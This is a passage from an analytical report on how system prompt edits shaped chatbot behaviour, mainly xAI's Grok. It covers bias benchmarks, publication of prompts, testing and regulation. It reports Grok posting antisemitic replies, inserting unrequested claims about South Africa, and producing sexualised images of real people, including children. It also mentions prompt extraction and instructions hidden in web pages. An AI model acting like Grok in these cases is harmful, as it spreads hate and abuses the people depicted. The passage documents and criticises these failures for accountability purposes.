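Models also ignore many instructions. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* tested models with system prompts that restricted them to one subject. The models accepted 85 to 99 percent of the permitted requests but refused only 18 to 58 percent of the forbidden ones. A better model would refuse more of them. A company would want a model to follow an instruction about copyright that closely, but would regret it if the instruction were like those of July 2025.

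A more capable model may also be better at recognizing when an instruction does not apply. Such a model might have left South Africa out of the reply Grok gave about a puppy in May 2025. Bernardelle and colleagues found a faint sign of this judgment. The larger models they tested generally gave steadier answers when the researchers changed only the order of the answer options, but this advantage disappeared when they reworded the questions.

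On balance, the claim that behavior is independent of capability is too strong. Capability seems to affect how much an instruction can change a model's behavior, although most of the evidence compares models of different sizes within a few open model families. Whoever writes the instruction still determines the direction of the change.

### Similar models from different companies

Two tests from around the same time ranked Grok, Gemini and their main competitors very differently. If general capability largely determined behavior, rival models of similar skill would behave alike.

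Anthropic, which competes with xAI and Google, published one of these tests in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025). The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair come from opposite political sides, such as one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policy. A model does well if it helps both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence.

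The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, ran the other. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 conversations held between August and October 2025. They covered anti-Jewish tropes, extremism and hostility to Zionists, and used survey questions, open-ended requests, longer conversations, document summaries and images. People and AI systems assessed the answers. The news agency JNS lists all six scores. Gizmodo confirms the highest and lowest, and gives the version of each model except Grok.

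| Company | Even-handedness, tested by Anthropic | Countering antisemitism and extremism, tested by the ADL |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1), 94% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 80 of 100 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 49 (Gemini 2.5) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 57 (GPT-5) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 21 (Grok) |
| Meta | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) | 31 (Llama 4) |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | 50 (R1) |

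Grok ranks second of the five companies on Anthropic's test and last on the ADL's, and the scoring rules explain much of the difference. Anthropic's test gives higher scores to models that do what both sides ask, and Grok 4 refused almost nothing. According to JNS, the ADL gave higher scores to models that declined an antisemitic request and explained why, and lower scores to those that complied.

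The subjects differ too. Most people would want a chatbot to present both parties' healthcare plans fairly, but not to treat Holocaust denial the same way. A model could also write equally good essays for both parties and still give a conservative answer when asked for its own opinion, so Grok's 96 percent doesn't contradict the shift the New York Times found.

Gizmodo reports that Grok largely passed the survey part of the ADL's test. On average, the six models scored highest on that part and lowest on document summaries, where some wrote arguments for a hateful theory without warning that it was harmful or offering a counterargument. Grok could therefore recognize many antisemitic claims when asked about them directly. Its low total score mostly reflects how it handled such claims when a user gave it a task, which is more a matter of behavior than knowledge.

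Compliance is only part of the explanation. Llama 4 refused more often than any other model in Anthropic's test but scored only 31 on the ADL's test. Claude did well on both, so a company can train and instruct a model to help both political parties and still rebut hateful claims.

Both testers had a stake in the outcome. Anthropic published its results as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke" AI (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*). It used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, although two competitors scored slightly higher than its own models. When OpenAI's GPT-5 graded a sample, the two graders agreed on 92 percent of pairs. They disagreed most about Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite answer that avoided the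 request, so Llama's 66 percent depends on the grader more than the other scores do. The ADL decides what counts as antisemitism in its index, and people publicly disagree about whether hostility to Zionism should count.

Neither test isolates the effect of the system prompt. Anthropic ran Grok, Llama and Claude with their companies' system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it acknowledges that a system prompt can appreciably change the result. The 59-point gap between Claude and Grok on the ADL's index shows that competing models sold for much the same purposes can behave very differently, but the gap may come from training, instructions or filters.

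### Consequences for forecasting

Forecasters often predict the ability of future models from the computing power and data that companies use in training. A common form of the curve for a model's average prediction error is

error = floor + a × compute^(−b)

Here the floor is the error that no amount of computing power removes, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from earlier models. The curve can be reasonably accurate over a wide range, but it has no term for the system prompt. Even someone who knew Grok's skills perfectly on 13 May 2025 could not have used them to predict what it would post the next day.

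Forecasts of behavior therefore need information beyond capability. The Decoder describes xAI's prompt changes as quick and cheap, so a prediction of Grok's political answers could be outdated within hours, while a prediction of its mathematical skill might hold for months. Some of the decisions followed a pattern, and Musk's public complaints were a better guide to Grok's new answers on political violence and Western civilization than any estimate of xAI's computing power.

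Capability forecasts can still help predict how much an edit will change a model's behavior, though not what the edit will be. If more capable models keep getting better at following instructions, a given edit should have a larger effect on average, whether good or bad.

The companies are disclosing less of the information that both kinds of forecast need. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI companies on what they publish, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Major gaps in disclosure included computing resources and the effects of models after release.

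### Cases chosen because they went wrong

The five cases became famous because they were bad, so they are weak evidence of what usually happens when a company edits a prompt. Anthropic says it regularly updates Claude's system prompt, and in 2025 it added instructions on political balance without any comparable scandal. If a company made 200 edits in a year and three caused an outcry, someone who studied only those three would conclude that prompt edits are disastrous, though only 1.5 percent of them were. Nobody has published the real figures.

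Relying on reported cases can also hide harm. Reporters noticed Grok's worst replies because they were public and grotesque. A small slant in a private app, or an edit that made a chatbot slightly worse at arithmetic, would not make the news. Counting scandals could therefore overstate how often edits have dramatic effects and understate how often they have any effect.

Four of the five cases also come from one company, whose owner argued with his chatbot in public and promised to correct it. They are good evidence that a few lines of text can drastically change a chatbot's behavior within a day, but weak evidence about how often this happens at Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, where different people approve the edits and the models are trained differently, which limits what an edit can do.

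## Who can see or test a change of instructions?

At most AI companies, only staff can read a chatbot's instructions or know when they change. The companies test new models before release, but they can rewrite a released model's instructions in minutes.

### Tests before release, edits afterward

The update behind the July posts changed the text that an existing model received. xAI did not say whether staff had tested that text as they test new models.

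xAI (2026) has since published a framework for severe risks, which took effect on 30 June 2026. It requires xAI to evaluate a model before releasing it to the public and to carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year. In between, xAI "may" run smaller evaluations in four situations: when it releases an updated model, after a serious incident, when a new use of the model materially raises the risk, or when its grounds for accepting the risk have changed. The list does not include a new system prompt.

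The same framework lists system prompts among xAI's safeguards because they instruct the model to refuse clearly criminal requests. An employee who rewrites the prompt could therefore weaken a safeguard without triggering a test. xAI could decide that such an edit changes its grounds for accepting the risk, but the framework does not require xAI to do so.

The framework is also mainly about disasters. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and large-scale manipulation. Neither antisemitic replies nor an unrequested paragraph about South Africa fits easily under any of these. xAI's December version (2025) did limit one everyday behavior by setting a 50 percent ceiling on dishonesty, but the 2026 sections on evaluation do not give that limit.

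Testing an edit need not take long. If a new instruction spoils one ordinary reply in 100, and staff send the model 300 ordinary questions, the chance of seeing at least one bad reply is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If the instruction spoils only one reply in 1,000, the chance falls to 26 percent, and staff would need about 3,000 questions to get back to 95. The May edit, which put South Africa into replies about baseball and a puppy, would very probably have failed the 300-question test. Much of the damage from the July instructions came in replies to hostile posts, so a test of only polite questions could have missed it.

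xAI relies partly on the public to find problems after release. In its December framework it says that Grok's presence on X exposes the model to public scrutiny and speeds up the discovery of risks. Users did catch the edits of February and May 2025 quickly, but only after other people had seen the replies. xAI also acknowledges that most people use AI in private, which makes outside reports less useful. A bad edit to the Grok app could therefore last longer than a bad edit to @grok.

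Outsiders can test the finished product. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok in January through the mobile app, the website and the @grok account. Its testers used accounts with stated ages of 13 to 17 and tried several settings, including Kids Mode and Conspiracy Mode. They concluded that Grok did not effectively identify teenage users. A test like this covers the whole product, including the prompt, the filters and the surrounding code, so it cannot show which part caused a problem. Its results may also be out of date after the next edit.

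### xAI's public prompts

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub after the South African episode. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the repository held prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the @grok account and a feature that explains posts on X. It also held the text that xAI places ahead of developers' own prompts in the API. The license let anyone reuse the prompts.

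xAI's public repository of Grok's prompts records each edit with its date, so outsiders could check the changes. Reporters found the "politically incorrect" line there in July 2025, and the New York Times could rerun old prompts because xAI had published them.

The record was incomplete, however. Willison pointed out that at least one of the lines xAI blamed for the July posts had never appeared in it. He called xAI's manual updating inadequate and recommended that the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

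With automatic updating, staff would not have to remember to upload each edit. But it might not have caught the July fault, because xAI said a code change had added the old instructions to the model's input. To catch that, xAI would have to publish the full text the code assembles, or at least everything in it that does not come from users.

The same month, users reported that Grok 4 Heavy, which cost $300 a month, cut off its replies when they asked for its prompt. This seemed to contradict xAI's stated view that "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do". Willison later added that an interface fault might be the cause.

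In September 2026, the repository was ten months out of date. SpaceXAI's GitHub page listed its last update as 18 November 2025, the day after xAI published safety figures for Grok 4.1. The company has since released Grok 4.20, Grok 4.5 and, in August 2026, Grok 4.6 (xAI, 2026). It was still updating other projects on GitHub, including three on 10 September. The page also showed 66 open issues and 27 proposed changes to the prompts, so the public comments that xAI had invited in May 2025 were accumulating.

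Nobody outside the company can check whether the prompts changed in those ten months. They probably did, since the company edited them four times in ten days in July 2025.

### What the other companies publish

| Company | Instructions for its chatbot | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published since August 2024, with a log of changes | Covers Claude's website and mobile apps, not the API; leaves out the descriptions of the model's tools |
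| xAI | Published since May 2025 | Lines live in July 2025 were missing; no update from 18 November 2025 to September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Not published for ChatGPT | Its Model Spec describes how models should behave, but is not the text they receive |
| Google | Not published for Gemini | Google never released the instructions behind the 2024 pictures either |

The entries for OpenAI and Google are based on the Future of Life Institute's late 2025 comparison. The institute also found no published prompts for the main models of Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products, which leaves out xAI.

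A log of changes lets outsiders compare versions. Willison had an AI coding tool turn Anthropic's page into a series of dated files, then used them to write notes on how the instructions changed between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Nobody can do this for Gemini or ChatGPT without first extracting the prompt from the chatbot.

Without an official record, even specialists get the history wrong. The Future of Life Institute dates the February 2025 Grok edit to 2024. Neumann and colleagues attribute Grok's July posts to "unauthorized changes", which was the explanation xAI gave for Grok's behavior in May.

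### What users want to know

Neumann and colleagues conducted one of the few studies of what users think about system prompts. They collected 1,309 prompts from company publications and from public collections, many of which contained leaked prompts. They sorted the contents into seven topics, such as safety rules, communication style and the role the AI should play. They then showed real examples to 109 people and asked them about benefits, risks, disclosure and control.

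The participants divided 100 points among ten possible risks and gave the most, 16.4 on average, to the risk that a prompt would build a biased worldview into the chatbot. They were most comfortable with safety instructions and least comfortable with instructions that give the AI a role or identity. One worried that companies might manipulate a chatbot "to give answers that would benefit the companies". xAI's February edit would have benefited the company's owner in this way.

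On disclosure, 68 percent definitely wanted some transparency, 21 percent said it depended on the situation, and 11 percent wanted none. However, 73 percent accepted that publishing prompts carries security risks, 57 percent that people could misuse the prompts, and 40 percent that someone could use them as a political weapon.

Only 27 percent wanted the complete prompt, and 23 percent preferred a summary. This is understandable, since the official Anthropic prompts in the collection averaged about 11,700 characters and xAI's about 3,200. About 55 percent wanted the information when the company updates the system. A GitHub page doesn't provide that, because users would have to know it exists and keep checking it.

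About 79 percent of participants also wanted to influence the prompt, usually by setting preferences or choosing among ready-made options, but only 8 percent wanted to edit it freely.

The sample was small and probably better informed than the public. More than three-quarters used AI at least several times a week, and only 12 percent did not know that system prompts existed. People also tend to favor transparency in surveys when they give up nothing for it, so the share who would read a published prompt may be lower than the 89 percent who wanted at least some transparency.

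### The case for and against publication

When a company publishes its system prompts, outsiders can hold it responsible for them. If xAI tells Grok to distrust the media, readers can see that someone at xAI decided this, and they can compare Grok's answers before and after the change. If the prompts are secret, a company can blame users, the training data or a rogue employee, and outsiders have little evidence to check its explanation against.

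Companies have reasons to keep prompts private. Someone who knows the exact rules can word a request to get around them, and attackers who hide instructions in web pages can imitate the prompt's format. Competitors can copy a prompt that took months of trial and error to develop. A company may also fear that people will quote one line out of context.

Keeping a prompt secret protects it less than it seems to, because users extract prompts anyway. Neumann and colleagues took 170 of their general-purpose prompts from community collections and only 32 from official sources. They could check the community prompts against a product's code only where that code was public. Still, if several people get the same text out of a chatbot with different tricks, the text is probably genuine. A determined attacker can therefore often get the prompt, but ordinary users who want to know why an answer changed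 usually won't try.

xAI also has separate filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons, and publishing an instruction about politics or tone would not reveal how they work. A company could keep its security instructions private and publish the editorial ones, with a dated log. xAI's December framework already allows something similar for safety reports, which the company may redact for the public and show in full to vetted testers or government agencies.

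A published prompt does not show behavior that comes from training. The Decoder noted that Grok 4's official prompt gave no hint of the model's searches for Musk's opinions. Even when an instruction is published, readers cannot always predict what it will do. Published prompts are most useful when someone also runs them.

### Rules that reach the instructions

The US government has made system prompts part of federal purchasing. On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order describes a model that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures, but it does not name Google.

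The neutrality rule bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order directs the White House budget office to let vendors meet this rule by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or its evaluations, and to avoid demanding the weights where practicable. A vendor could therefore use a slanted prompt and still comply, as long as it disclosed the slant. The budget office issued its guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. These rules bind agencies and their suppliers, so they do not protect someone who tags @grok on X.

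California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. xAI wrote its December framework to comply. A prompt edit doesn't change the model's weights, so it would be hard to call the result a modified model. The act also focuses on catastrophic risk. Under the definition reproduced in xAI's framework, that means the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, and none of the Grok or Gemini episodes comes close to that scale.

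Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to write a report on each of their most advanced models and send it to the EU's AI Office, not to the public. The report must include the system prompt and explain which principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must follow the AI Act, the law behind it. xAI signed the safety chapter in 2025, and its June 2026 framework uses the chapter's terms.

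Regulators would then have a copy of the prompt as it stood when the company wrote its report. If the prompt changed four times in ten days, that copy would soon be out of date.

### The image edits of January 2026

Regulators have already forced one quick change to a deployed version of Grok, over pictures it had altered. In late December 2025, X users began replying to photos of women with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. Reuters counted 102 such attempts in ten minutes on 2 January. Some of the pictures showed children.

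On 9 January, X limited image generation by @grok to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia followed on the 11th. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. California's attorney general announced another on the 14th, and later that day xAI said that X users could no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothing. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after X announced further safeguards.

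Governments got this result without reading Grok's instructions, because anyone could see the pictures. They pressed xAI to change what the product allowed and let the company decide how. Even after the change, paying users on X and people using the separate app and website could still make such pictures. A restriction on one version of Grok had again left others unchanged. In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok had broken the country's privacy law.

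The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its service, including the spread of manipulated sexual images. In France, a criminal investigation of X covers Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. Investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, and Musk did not attend a hearing on 20 April.

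The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring a test of changes made after release. It requires the largest platforms to assess their risks every year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Adding an image editor to X clearly fits that description, but adding a few lines to @grok's prompt might not, even though xAI said three such lines were enough to make it post hate speech.
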